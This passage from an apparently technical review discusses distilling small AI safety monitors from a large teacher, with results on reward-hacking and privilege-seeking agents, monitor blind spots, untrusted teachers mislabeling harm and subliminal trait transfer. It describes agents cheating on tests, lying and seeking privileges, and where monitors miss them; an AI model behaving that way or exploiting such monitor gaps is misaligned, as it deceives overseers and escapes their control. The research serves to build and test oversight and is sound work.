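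SHADE-Arena also accounts for most of the 27B's gain from training, 0.046 of the 0.061. On the other five sets, the 27B's average rose from about 0.957 to 0.975, the same as K3's. That is a real improvement, but the starting score was already so high that these tests leave very little room to measure one.

### Soft targets against hard labels

To measure what the teacher's probabilities contribute, Ferrao and Kumar also trained both students on the known labels and kept everything else the same, including the filter. The filter had removed every transcript on which the teacher and the label disagreed, so the remaining labels all match the teacher's verdicts. The two versions of each student therefore differ only in whether the student learns how confident the teacher was.

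| Student | Test sets, hard labels | Test sets, soft targets | Validation set, hard labels | Validation set, soft targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, mean of three runs | 0.716 | 0.792 | 0.833 | 0.903 |
| 27B, one run | 0.904 | 0.909 | 0.966 | 0.922 |

These scores use ordinary precision and the short instruction. The released 27B is given the full specification when it scores a transcript, which accounts for part of the difference between 0.909 and 0.951.

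For the 4B model, the worst of three runs with soft targets (0.777) beat the best of three runs with hard labels (0.746). Training on hard labels raised the untrained model's score by 0.098, and training on the teacher's confidence instead added another 0.076.

*Distilling BERT into Simple Neural Networks with Unlabeled Transfer Data* (2019) reports only a narrow advantage for soft targets, because the teacher's probabilities were nearly as extreme as hard labels, especially with the larger teacher. This gave reason to expect less benefit from the probabilities of K3, which is far larger than either teacher, but they evidently still contained information that the 4B could use.

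One possible explanation is that the teacher's probabilities show how hard each case is to classify, which *Knowledge Distillation as Semiparametric Inference* (2021) credits to Vapnik and Izmailov (2015). Suppose K3 gives a harmful transcript only 0.6 because the evidence is thin. A hard label would still train the small model towards certainty, and if the model can't follow the evidence, it might get there only by memorising some incidental feature of the transcript. This would explain why the weaker student benefits more from K3's probabilities.

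Ferrao and Kumar suggest that soft targets did little for the 27B because it was already close to its teacher, but they say they can't separate this explanation from the model's size. In another experiment, which partly addresses this, they trained probes on activations from halfway through the untrained 27B. Soft targets improved every probe design they tried, by 0.011 to 0.057. The underlying model was the same size, so size alone can't explain why the full monitor gained nothing. The selected probes scored at most 0.861, well below K3. Soft targets may therefore help any learner that still performs well below its teacher.

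A result from outside monitoring also suggests that soft targets add little for large students. In *Releasing the Inner Jev*, Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis (2026) trained models to choose among given options in one pass, for example to route a support request or check a request against a policy. When they replaced the soft targets with hard labels for a 31B model, its score fell from 84.4 to 84.1 out of 100, well within the 2.1-point margin of error. Training had raised that model's score by about 5 points overall, so it did have room to improve.

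The 27B scored 0.044 higher with hard labels on the validation set, but slightly lower on the test sets. The validation set contains the same kinds of invented transcripts as two of the training collections. Hard labels may have taught the 27B regularities that hold only in such transcripts, like the accidental clues that Xu and Gao found in planted errors. This is only a guess, because each version was run once.

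### What the teacher adds when the true labels are known

Ferrao and Kumar had the correct label for every training transcript, so a developer in their position could consider training without a teacher. The labels seem to be enough for the 27B model, but the 4B model would lose nearly half of its improvement without the teacher's confidence.

Neither comparison fully removes the teacher's influence, because K3's verdicts also determined which transcripts the hard-label students trained on. This selection excluded the 852 transcripts where the label could have corrected K3's verdict. The proper baseline for a developer who has labels and doubts the teacher would be a student trained on all 8,688 labels.

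Having a teacher but no labels is closer to what developers face with real agent logs. The single 4B run without the filter fits this case because its loss does not depend on the labels. It scored 0.776, far above the untrained model's 0.618 and above all three runs with hard labels. The 4B therefore learned more from K3's probabilities alone than from correct labels, even though about one in ten of K3's verdicts contradicted the label. Real logs would still be harder to learn from because so few of their transcripts are harmful.

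Distillation can also combine labels and probabilities without discarding transcripts. Fang and colleagues describe a Bayesian form that treats the teacher's guidance and the observed labels as two sources of evidence. Geuter and colleagues use a much simpler version, averaging the label and the teacher's probability to get the target for public datasets. If K3 gave 0.8 to a transcript labeled "harmful", the target would be 0.9. If the label were "benign", the target would be 0.4, which corrects the verdict but still marks the case as difficult. Averaging looks like a promising alternative to Gleipnir's filter, particularly for the hard cases that the filter discards.

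A developer who doesn't trust any larger model could try using the student as its own teacher. *General Decision Models* (2026) describes a method in which a model reasons about a question and then learns to give its final probabilities without the reasoning. The method worked on Qwen3.5-4B and Qwen3.8-27B, the two models behind Gleipnir, though on general decisions rather than agent transcripts. It can only help if reasoning improves the model's verdicts, and reasoning did not improve those of Ferrao and Kumar's untrained 9B monitor.

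### Reward hacking and the choice of threshold

Agents that write code sometimes pass the tests without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Gomez (2026) studied this in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, using nine programming problems with defective tests. Some tests rejected valid solutions, and others contained wrong data. Gomez counted a run as a hack if the agent wrote expected answers directly into its program or changed the test files.

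Ferrao and Kumar scored 124 hacks and 1,823 legitimate runs from this project, produced by 15 agent models. They had not used any of these runs to train or adjust Gleipnir. For each monitor, they kept the threshold they had set beforehand, a score that only 1% of the benign transcripts in the six test sets exceed.

| Monitor | pAUROC@20 | Hacks flagged | Legitimate runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
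| Kimi K3 (teacher) | 0.652 | 53% | 6.0% |
| Gleipnir 27B | 0.673 | 28% | 1.1% |
| Gleipnir 4B | 0.283 | 2% | 0.2% |

K3 and the 27B rank the runs about equally well. K3 caught almost twice as many hacks because its threshold turned out to be much more lenient on this kind of work, and it also raised more than five times as many false alarms. About 38% of K3's alarms were real, compared with 64% of the 27B's (35 hacks and 20 legitimate runs). A fair comparison would set both thresholds to give the same number of false alarms.

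The 4B's catch rate is low for a different reason. It is far worse at ranking hacks than the other two monitors, so no threshold would bring it level with them. It caught 3 of the 124 hacks here, although distillation had closed half of the gap between it and the teacher on the six test sets.

More than half of the hacks (69) come from one problem, which accepts many valid answers but has a visible test that accepts only one. The agents wrote a correct general program and then added the expected sample answer, so the program still gives valid answers to every input. The 27B flagged 3% of these hacks and K3 flagged 26%. On the other four problems with hacks, the 27B flagged 60%, K3 flagged 87% and the 4B flagged 5%. Ferrao and Kumar chose this split after they had seen the scores, so it explains the result but isn't a separate test.

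The labels on this problem are disputable, as they were for the flight bookings. Adding a sample answer to a correct program counts as a hack, but the reviewers accepted 15 runs in which the agent edited the defective test itself. The monitors' instructions cover agents that cheat on a test but don't mention tests that are wrong. A small model is unlikely to have learned the distinction from a teacher that had no rule for it.

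The 4B did much better on another set of hacks, in which Qwen3.8-27B worked on tasks where one test contradicts the instructions. Training raised its pAUROC@20 from 0.686 to 0.935, close to K3's 0.943, and it flagged 75% of the 57 cheats and none of the honest runs. In almost all of the cheats, the agent had stated in its code or comments that it was cheating. When Ferrao and Kumar deleted the comments, the share of cheats the 4B flagged fell to 50%, while the 27B's share rose from 84% to 89%. The 4B may have been relying partly on the agent's admissions. A second set of 37 cheats doesn't support this, since both monitors flagged at least as many without the comments.

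A monitor can also rank transcripts well and still miss most of the harm. In one small test, agents took turns working on a company's code, and some tried to give themselves extra privileges. The 4B ranked these sessions at least as well as K3 (0.789 against 0.684, with wide margins of error), but it flagged only 5 of the 19 harmful sessions, while K3 flagged 13. In another test, some agents lied to a colleague to get it to run a costly diagnostic. Training did not improve how well the 27B ranked the liars, but it raised their median score from 0.055 to 0.562. The trained 27B flagged 5 of the 30 liars, the untrained 27B flagged none, and K3 flagged 18.

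pAUROC@20 measures only ranking, so it doesn't show whether a threshold keeps working when the agent's task changes. The catch rates at a 1% false-positive rate reported earlier don't show this either, because Ferrao and Kumar set a new threshold for each test set, while a deployed monitor keeps the same threshold until somebody changes it.

Resetting a threshold takes far less work than retraining a monitor. Ferrao and Kumar advise developers to set it on their own benign traffic, which needs few labels because nearly all real traffic is benign. A developer who can review 1,000 of every 100,000 runs could take the 1,000 with the highest scores, whatever those scores are. The review would catch as much harm as the monitor's ranking allows. This method would help the 4B with the privilege-seeking agents but do little for it on Gomez's hacks.

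### Where the results may not carry over

All of Gleipnir's training targets come from K3, so Ferrao and Kumar can't tell whether a different teacher would have done better. This matters most for the 4B student, because a weaker teacher might suit such a small model better if training on verdicts has the kind of capacity gap that Busbridge and colleagues found in text prediction.

The 27B result comes from a single run, and another run could have scored differently. The three 4B runs differed only in the order of their training data, but their scores on the test sets varied by up to 0.036. The run with the highest validation score had the lowest test score, so a developer choosing among the three by validation score would have picked the worst one.

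The private reasoning left in the STRIDE transcripts is also a problem for Gleipnir, because it affects 15.4% of the 8,688 training transcripts. Ferrao and Kumar noticed it only after collecting K3's probabilities. They left it in because removing it for the students alone would have given the teacher evidence that the students lacked. Some of K3's confidence may therefore rest on an agent's private admission of what it was doing, and a student can't learn to judge actions from such a target. The six test sets contain no private reasoning, so this flaw can't have inflated the scores directly, but it may have lowered them.

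K3 also did worse on long transcripts. Sinha and colleagues had dropped all transcripts over 28,000 tokens, which removed 650 of the 1,500 from SHADE-Arena. Among the rest, K3 scored 0.663 on the shortest quarter and 0.499 on the longest. Agents that work for hours produce transcripts well over 28,000 tokens, and the published averages are weak evidence of how a monitor would do on those.

Scores also fall sharply, for Gleipnir and for other low-cost monitors, on attacks that people designed to get past monitors.

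## Which of the teacher's mistakes the student copies

A student can learn good judgment from a teacher that is sometimes wrong. Kimi K3's verdicts contradicted the known labels on about one in ten of the transcripts it scored for Gleipnir, but the 4B student trained on all of its scores still improved a great deal. The best-known evidence comes from research on weak-to-strong generalization, in which a strong student trained on a weaker teacher's labels outperforms the teacher.

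Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. They trained it on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a second copy of the larger model on correct labels, to see how well it could have done. Their measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

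$$\mathrm{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the copy trained on correct labels. If the teacher scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 75%, the student has recovered half the gap between teacher and ceiling. A student that copied all of the teacher's answers, including the mistakes, would also score 60% and recover none of it.

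All the models came from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. On chess puzzles, recovery ranged from almost nothing with the smallest teachers to over 40% when teacher and student were close in size. When predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, students recovered only about 10%. That task is the closest of the three to monitoring because in both, a model judges another model's output.

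### Random errors and learnable ones

Burns and colleagues suggest that a strong student already understands the task from its pretraining, and the labels mainly show it which part of its knowledge to use. A wrong label conflicts with what the student knows, so the student often fails to learn it. With more training, however, students begin to learn the teacher's mistakes, and those with much weaker teachers often got better and then worse during a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping at the best moment would have recovered another 15 percentage points of the gap, but finding that moment requires correct labels. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical support for stopping early and shows that the teacher's accuracy and calibration limit how good the student can get.

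Burns and colleagues also tried a loss that reinforced the student's confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the label. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, this raised the median recovery on language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The technique would be risky for a small monitor, because its own answers are what need correcting.

The kind of mistake mattered as well as the number. In one experiment, Burns and colleagues kept the error rate fixed and changed which labels were wrong. Students often kept improving throughout training when random examples were mislabeled, but they picked up the errors much faster when the longest examples were mislabeled, an easy rule to learn. In the most extreme test, each prompt ended with a sentence that gave the teacher's answer, so the student could copy it without understanding the task. The average recovery fell from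 about 20% to 0.2%.

Random errors do little harm because they preserve the order of the student's scores. Suppose a teacher reverses 20% of its verdicts at random. If transcripts of one kind are harmful 90% of the time, the teacher labels them "harmful" 74% of the time ($0.9 \times 0.8 + 0.1 \times 0.2$). If transcripts of another kind are harmful 10% of the time, it labels them "harmful" 26% of the time. With enough examples, the student learns 0.74 and 0.26 instead of 0.90 and 0.10. In general, an error rate of $\varepsilon$ turns a true frequency $p$ into $\varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)p$. As long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, the order of the scores stays the same, and so does pAUROC@20.

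Now suppose the teacher makes no random errors but labels every use of a borrowed administrator token harmless. This may affect far fewer labels than random errors would, but no example contradicts the rule, so the student can learn it as easily as a correct one. More data would help the student average out random errors but would reinforce this one.

Later research measured how often students avoid their teachers' errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained students of 7 to 9 billion parameters on labels from teachers of 1 to 3 billion. For comparison, they trained a copy of each student on correct labels. On test questions that the teacher got wrong and this copy got right, the student trained on the teacher's labels was right 71.9% of the time. The student also learned some things that the copy did not, since it was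 right 42.2% of the time on questions that the teacher got right and the copy got wrong.

Removing unreliable labels helps further. Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026), in *Trust Functions*, trained a small network to predict from a teacher's internal activations whether each of its labels was correct, then kept only the labels with the best scores. In one test, the teacher answered 43.1% of multiple-choice questions correctly. A 13B student scored 73.8% before training, 74.7% after training on randomly chosen labels from this teacher, 80.9% after training on the filtered labels, and 81.2% after training on correct labels. The filter also worked on benchmarks it had not trained on if they used the same format, but it did worse on other formats, for instance when moved from multiple-choice questions to chess. To use this method, a developer would need correct labels for some related task and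 access to the teacher's activations, which an open model like K3 provides and most commercial models do not.

Theoretical results are more mixed. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) proves that in one simple type of network the student's error can scale as the square of the teacher's, so cutting the teacher's error tenfold cuts the student's a hundredfold. It also identifies conditions under which the student doesn't improve on the teacher at all. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies teachers that rely on shortcuts. If unusual cases are as common in the student's data as in the teacher's, the student always improves on the teacher given enough labels. If the proportions differ, the student may not improve however many labels it gets.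 This is a concern for monitors because the mix of tasks in real agent logs changes constantly.

### A small student under a large teacher

A small trusted monitor has less knowledge than its teacher, so it has little basis for departing from a wrong label. Burns and colleagues found that smaller students matched their teachers' mistakes more often than larger students did, even though the larger students had more capacity to imitate. The students in that work were stronger than their teachers, so it is a guess that the trend continues for students weaker than their teachers. Liu and colleagues cite several studies in which distillation from a strong teacher to a weak student made the student less accurate on minority groups in the data.

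In *What Makes a Strong Model?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the same linear regression framework to analyse strong students with weak teachers and weak students with strong teachers. A strong student filters out noise that its weak teacher picked up in training. A weak student benefits because its strong teacher's answers contain fine detail that the student could not have told apart from noise in the original data. On this account, a small monitor gains from distillation by learning what the teacher knows, and it has no special ability to correct the teacher.

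Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of the reverse case in *ErrOPD*. They trained teachers with 4 to 32 billion parameters to end a list one item early in about 20% of their outputs. The students had 0.8 to 7 billion parameters and almost never made this mistake beforehand. They picked it up to different degrees depending on the training method.

| What the student trained on | Rise in the student's error rate |
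|---|---|
| Text that the teacher wrote | 19 to 23 percentage points |
| The student's own text, moving towards the teacher's choices (forward KL) | 13 to 23 points |
| The student's own text, with the teacher grading the student's choices (reverse KL) | Under 0.05 points |

KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, which gives different results depending on which set comes first. Let $p$ be the teacher's probability of making the mistake at some point and $s$ the student's. Forward KL pushes the student's log-odds towards the mistake in proportion to $p - s$. Reverse KL pushes them in proportion to

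$$s(1-s)\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p} - \log\frac{s}{1-s}\right).$$

If the student almost never makes the mistake, $s(1-s)$ is close to zero, and so is the gradient of reverse KL with respect to the student's logit. When the teacher makes the mistake with probability $p = 0.2$ and the student with probability $s = 0.0007$, the gradient of forward KL is about fifty times as large.

The soft-target loss that Ferrao and Kumar used for Gleipnir has a slope of $s - p$, so it is the forward kind. Monitors that learn to write a teacher's rationales train on text the teacher wrote, which is also the forward kind. Both methods that developers have used to distil agent monitors are therefore the kind that passed the mistake on.

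Switching to reverse KL wouldn't be a reliable defence. When Li, Jiang and colleagues trained for five times as long, one student acquired the mistake in three of eight runs. Versions of that student that already made the mistake in as little as 0.11% of their outputs picked it up within the original training time. Testing could also miss the inherited mistake. In one model family, it showed up when the researchers sampled outputs at random, but not when they tested only the student's most likely output.

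These mistakes were simple ones, such as a short list, a repeated ID or a wrong number in a database query, and any small model can reproduce them. A small student may be unable to copy a misjudgment that rests on a long chain of inference.

### Working out what gets through

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) analyses a model simple enough to show exactly which errors a limited student inherits. Suppose the correct harm score for a transcript is a weighted sum of three kinds of evidence: how destructive the agent's commands were (weight 3), how much the agent left out of its summary (weight 4), and whether it lacked a permission that the user might have given two hundred steps earlier (weight 1). The true weights are $f = (3, 4, 1)$ and the teacher's are $f + e$, where $e$ is its error. The student is too small to track permissions, so its third weight is always zero.

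Let $P$ be the projection that keeps the first two weights and sets the third to zero. A student that imitates the teacher as well as it can will learn $P(f + e)$. Its distance from the truth is

$$f - P(f+e) = (I-P)f - Pe.$$

The two parts are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up:

$$\text{student's squared error} = |(I-P)f|^2 + |Pe|^2.$$

The term $|(I-P)f|^2$ measures the part of the truth that the student can't represent, so the student misses it no matter who the teacher is. The term $|Pe|^2$ measures the part of the teacher's error that the student can represent, and the student copies all of it. The student doesn't copy the rest of the teacher's error because it can't represent it.

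| | Teacher A | Teacher B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's error $e$ | (0.5, 0, 2) | (2, 0, 0.5) |
| Teacher's weights | (3.5, 4, 3) | (5, 4, 1.5) |
| Teacher's squared error | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Student's weights | (3.5, 4, 0) | (5, 4, 0) |
| Student's squared error | 1.25 | 5 |
| Squared difference between student and teacher | 9 | 2.25 |

Teachers A and B are equally accurate, but A's student is much more accurate than its teacher, while B's is less accurate. Teacher A's errors are mostly about permissions, which its student ignores. Teacher B gives too much weight to destructive commands. Its student copies that error in full and also loses what the teacher got right about permissions. A student trained on a perfect teacher would still have an error of 1.

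B's student also imitates its teacher better, so a developer who watched only the distillation loss would prefer it, even though its scores are further from the truth. Hara and Hino (2026), in *Knowledge Distillation under Teacher Misspecification*, prove a version of this for a type of neural network. As they steadily enlarge a component of the truth that the teacher can't represent, the student's imitation error stays exactly the same while its true error rises. To diagnose the problem, they suggest subtracting the imitation error from the true error, which gives 2.75 for B's student and −7.75 for A's in the table. A large positive result means the developer needs a better teacher, while a large imitation error suggests that the student is too small.

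Computing the teacher's true error requires correct labels, however much unlabelled data is available. The teacher's output is $f + e$, where $f$ is the truth and $e$ is the teacher's error. If the truth were $f + h$ and the error $e - h$, every output would be the same, so unlabelled data can't distinguish the two cases. Li and Cai show that choosing between teachers can take few labels, because the number needed depends on how many differences between the candidate students remain unresolved, not on the size of the student. Without labels, a teacher's accuracy is a poor guide to its value to the student. In a simulation, the rank correlation between the two was 0.34 when the errors were structured, compared with 0.70 when they had no particular direction.

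More training data doesn't always remove the copied error either. In *Residual-as-Teacher*, Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026) prove that, for one class of learners, imitating a biased teacher can leave a constant error at any sample size. In their alternative, the developer measures the student's errors on cases with known answers, trains the teacher to predict those errors on new cases, and uses the predictions to correct the student. This reduced the effect of the teacher's bias in simulations and on an image classification task. Adapting the method to monitors would take some work because it requires training the teacher, and Ferrao and Kumar did not train K3 for its task.

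The projection model uses squared error, while monitors usually train on a logarithmic loss. It also assumes that the student's features stay fixed, while training can change the features a language model uses. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. The worked example also assumes that the three kinds of evidence are unrelated. If agents without permission tend to write vague summaries, the student will use vagueness as a stand-in for missing permission and so copy some of teacher A's error.

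### When the teacher also did the work

A developer might use the same large model both as the agent and as the teacher for the monitor that watches it. If that model wrongly treats borrowing an access token as something that needs no permission, it will borrow tokens as an agent and label the practice acceptable as a teacher. Its labels could be right 95% of the time and still miss most of the harm the agent does.

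Goel and colleagues measured how often models share mistakes. Some agreement is due to chance. Two unrelated models that each answer 90% of questions correctly will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of them ($0.9^2 + 0.1^2$). The measure, in its simplest form, is how much of the remaining agreement the models achieve:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

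If the two models are each wrong on 10% of questions, and are both right or both wrong on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. They then fail together on 5.5% of questions instead of the 1% expected by chance. If one model judged the other's answers, it would misjudge 55% of the other's mistakes.

They then had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 exam questions without seeing the correct answers. Every judge gave higher scores to models that made the same mistakes as it did, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

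Choosing a teacher from another company helps only if its mistakes are different. Across 130 models, Goel and colleagues found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (Kuai, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also found more shared failures than chance would explain among 18 models from six families. The more failures a judge shared with a model, the more it tended to approve that model's wrong answers, with a correlation of about 0.5. Giving less weight to judges that shared failures with each other or with the model under review made their combined vote 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a simple majority vote.

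Neither study shows that similarity causes the bias, and exam questions are very different from decisions about what an agent may do. For example, two models could have the same gaps in their knowledge of chemistry and still disagree about whether an agent may use a borrowed token.

Distillation can itself create this kind of similarity. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The paper measures bias as the percentage by which a student's win rate under its own teacher exceeds its average under both teachers in the pair. A student that wins 60% of comparisons under its own teacher and 40% under the rival teacher therefore shows a bias of 20%. Averaged over two benchmarks,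 the bias ranged from −0.1% to 27.9%. It was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama and at least 16% for the other pairs. In further tests with students of several sizes, the smallest benefited most from this bias, possibly because they had learned little from their teachers beyond style and format.

In this experiment, large judges favoured their own students. With a distilled monitor, the student is the judge, and the work it judges may come from its teacher or a close relative of its teacher. Li, Sun and colleagues say that leakage could also occur when a judge is trained on another model's outputs, but their main experiment doesn't test this. A developer could test it with two teachers from different families. The developer would have both teachers label the same transcripts, train a separate copy of the same small model on each teacher's labels, and then have both copies judge agents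 from both families. If each copy missed more harm by agents from its own teacher's family than the other copy did, the bias would have passed through distillation.

### Spot-checking a teacher's labels

An untrusted teacher could also mislabel transcripts deliberately. The student would average out random errors, so the teacher's errors would have to be systematic for the student to copy them. For instance, the teacher could label one kind of harm as benign every time.

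The obvious defence is for people to check a random sample of the labels. If a share $q$ of the labels is wrong, the chance that $n$ random checks find no wrong label is $(1-q)^n$. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, the developer needs

$$(1-q)^n \le 0.05, \quad\text{so}\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-q)} \approx \frac{3}{q}.$$

| Share of labels that are wrong | Checks needed |
|---|---|
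| 10% | about 30 |
| 1% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 0.01% | about 30,000 |

If a developer checks 300 labels and finds no errors, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the labels are wrong. A training set of 8,688 transcripts could still have 86 wrong labels. Ferrao and Kumar's 9B student got most of its improvement from 996 transcripts, so 86 wrong labels that all contain the same exception might well be enough to teach the student that exception.

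Real agent logs are much harder to check. Suppose a teacher labels a million actions, of which 100 are harmful, and calls ten of the harmful ones benign. Those ten errors are 0.001% of the labels, and finding one takes about 300,000 random checks. The chance that $n$ random checks miss all the errors is about $(1-q)^n$, where $q$ is the error rate. Li and Cai's analysis contains the same factor, with $q$ as the probability of landing in a rare region, for the chance that $n$ randomly placed correct labels all miss that region.

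Checking the actions where errors are more likely reduces the work. If all ten errors involve credentials, and only 10,000 of the million actions do, then about 3,000 checks among those actions would be enough. But the developer has to guess the right category. The developer can also check cases where a second large model disagrees with the teacher, but this helps only to the extent that the two models make different mistakes.

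These numbers hold only if the reviewer recognises every wrong label on sight. If reviewers recognise only a share $r$ of the errors they look at, the number of checks rises to about $3/(qr)$. If they did no better than the Claude Code testers, who stopped 13.6% of the dangerous commands, a developer would need about $22/q$ checks instead of $3/q$, though someone hired to audit labels would presumably be more careful. No number of checks will find a kind of error that reviewers can't recognise, or a trait that passes to the student through data that never mentions it.

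A teacher whose verdicts are all correct can also mislead the student. A filter like Gleipnir's, which compares verdicts with known labels, would accept a teacher that gave one kind of harm a probability of 0.55 and every other kind 0.95. The student would learn to rank that kind lower, possibly below the threshold for an alarm. Where the true labels are known, a developer can check for this by comparing the teacher's average probability across kinds of harm.

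Random checks limit how often a model is wrong on average, but they can miss a single wrong answer that would be catastrophic. *Safe Distillation With a Powerful Untrusted AI* offers a theoretical solution to a narrow version of this problem. An untrusted AI supplies a model meant to imitate a trusted but expensive judge, and the model is badly wrong on one unknown input. Before deployment, a person collects the judge's answers to random inputs. Many possible models would fit those answers, and almost all of them are right about the dangerous input. During deployment, the person flags any input on which too many of them disagree with the supplied model. Counting them would take an impossible amount of computation, so the untrusted AI does it and proves to the person that the count is correct. The proof that this scheme works assumes that the dangerous input is random, whereas a hostile AI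 would choose it. Like a cascade, the scheme also uses the untrusted AI during deployment.

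## Traits that pass unseen through training data

In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through data that never mentions it. A teacher model that preferred owls generated lists of numbers, and another copy of the same model came to prefer owls after training on the lists.

### Learning to like cats from numbers

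In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. (LoRA, explained below, is a way to train a model that takes little compute.) They told the teacher that it loved cats and thought about them all the time, then asked it to continue short lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded any answer that contained more than numbers and separators, and kept 10,000 examples. The student was the same model without the instruction about cats. After training it on the numbers, they asked it 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?", 100 times each.

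The student mentioned cats in 39.0% of its answers, up from 9.5% before training. Across different values of one LoRA setting, the best result for each animal was a rise from 4.7% to 71.9% for eagles, from 8.9% to 50.4% for wolves and from 1.3% to 21.4% for owls. These results used Qwen's default system prompt, the standing instruction that the model reads before each question. With a different system prompt in both training and testing, wolves reached 97.9%. There was no effect for dolphins.

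Cloud and colleagues checked whether the numbers contained a clue that a reader could find. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that other language models could not identify the trait from the data, and neither could a model that saw the lists as examples in its prompt. Shuffling the numbers destroyed most of the effect, so their order seemed to matter more than which numbers the teacher favoured, though this may not hold for every model. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) replaced the numbers with random ones that matched only the teacher's frequencies, and students from one family of small models still acquired 40% to 92% of the usual preference.

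Traits mostly failed to transfer when the teacher and student were different models. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) reports that almost nothing passed to Qwen from data written by GPT-4o.

### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps to explain this failure. Suppose teacher and student start with identical weights, and training for some trait then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount $\Delta$. On any set of inputs, the teacher's outputs now differ from the student's by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small gradient step to reduce the squared difference between the outputs, its weights change by

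$$\delta = \eta\, J^{\top} J \Delta,$$

where $\eta$ is a positive step size. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is

$$\Delta \cdot \delta = \eta\, |J\Delta|^2 \ge 0.$$

A square can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher, whatever the inputs are. It moves the student towards the teacher unless the teacher's change has no effect on the outputs for those inputs. The inputs can be requests for numbers even if the trait concerns owls.

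A student with different starting weights has its own matrix $J'$ and would need a different change $\Delta'$ to acquire the trait. The push towards the trait is proportional to $(J'\Delta') \cdot (J\Delta)$, which can be positive or negative. In an invented example, a fondness for owls raises the teacher's score for the number 087 by 0.02 and lowers its score for 412 by 0.01. In a student with the same starting weights, the fondness would change both scores by the same amounts, so the push is $0.02^2 + 0.01^2 = 0.0005$. In a student with different starting weights, the fondness might lower 087 by 0.01 and raise 412 by 0.02. The push is then $-0.0004$, so training on the teacher's numbers slightly reduces the student's fondness for owls.

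The theorem covers a single small training step, whereas real training takes many, usually on sampled text. It also doesn't give the size of the effect. Experiments by Hadley and Gultepe support the idea that the link between animals and numbers is an accident of a particular set of weights. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy model as both teacher and student. The shift in preference became 1.9 times as large in one model and 1.3 times as large in another. If the link had come from meaning, such as a model that prefers cats writing more nines because cats have nine lives, the noise should have weakened it.

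In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) traced the trait to a single direction in the model's internal activations. The instruction to love an animal pushes the teacher's activations in that direction, and the student learns to push its own activations the same way. When they removed the direction from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Different models represent the same animal with different directions, and a direction taken from OLMo, another open model, made Qwen's numbers harder to predict instead of easier.

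### The dispute over LoRA

LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, leaves a model's original weights unchanged and trains a small add-on. For a weight matrix $W_0$ with $d$ rows and $k$ columns, the adapted matrix is

$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r} BA,$$

where $B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $k$ columns, and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. The rank $r$ limits what the add-on can learn. For a matrix of 4,000 by 4,000, full training adjusts 16 million weights, while LoRA with a rank of 8 trains 64,000.

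Nief and colleagues argue that subliminal learning is an artifact of this method. The table shows the percentage of answers in their experiments that mentioned the animal.

| Animal | Before training | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 128 | Rank 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 9.5 | 10.7 | 39.0 | 12.3 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Eagle | 4.7 | 16.6 | 22.8 | 21.1 | 71.9 | 6.5 |
| Owl | 1.3 | 0.8 | 10.9 | 16.1 | 13.5 | 0.9 |
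| Wolf | 8.9 | 1.0 | 20.8 | 50.4 | 37.1 | 10.3 |

Subliminal learning is strongest at some middle LoRA rank, nearly gone at rank 512, and absent when all the weights are trained. The proposed explanation is that at certain ranks the LoRA adapter learns to reproduce the teacher's numbers in a way that also changes the student's favourite animal. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with LoRA.

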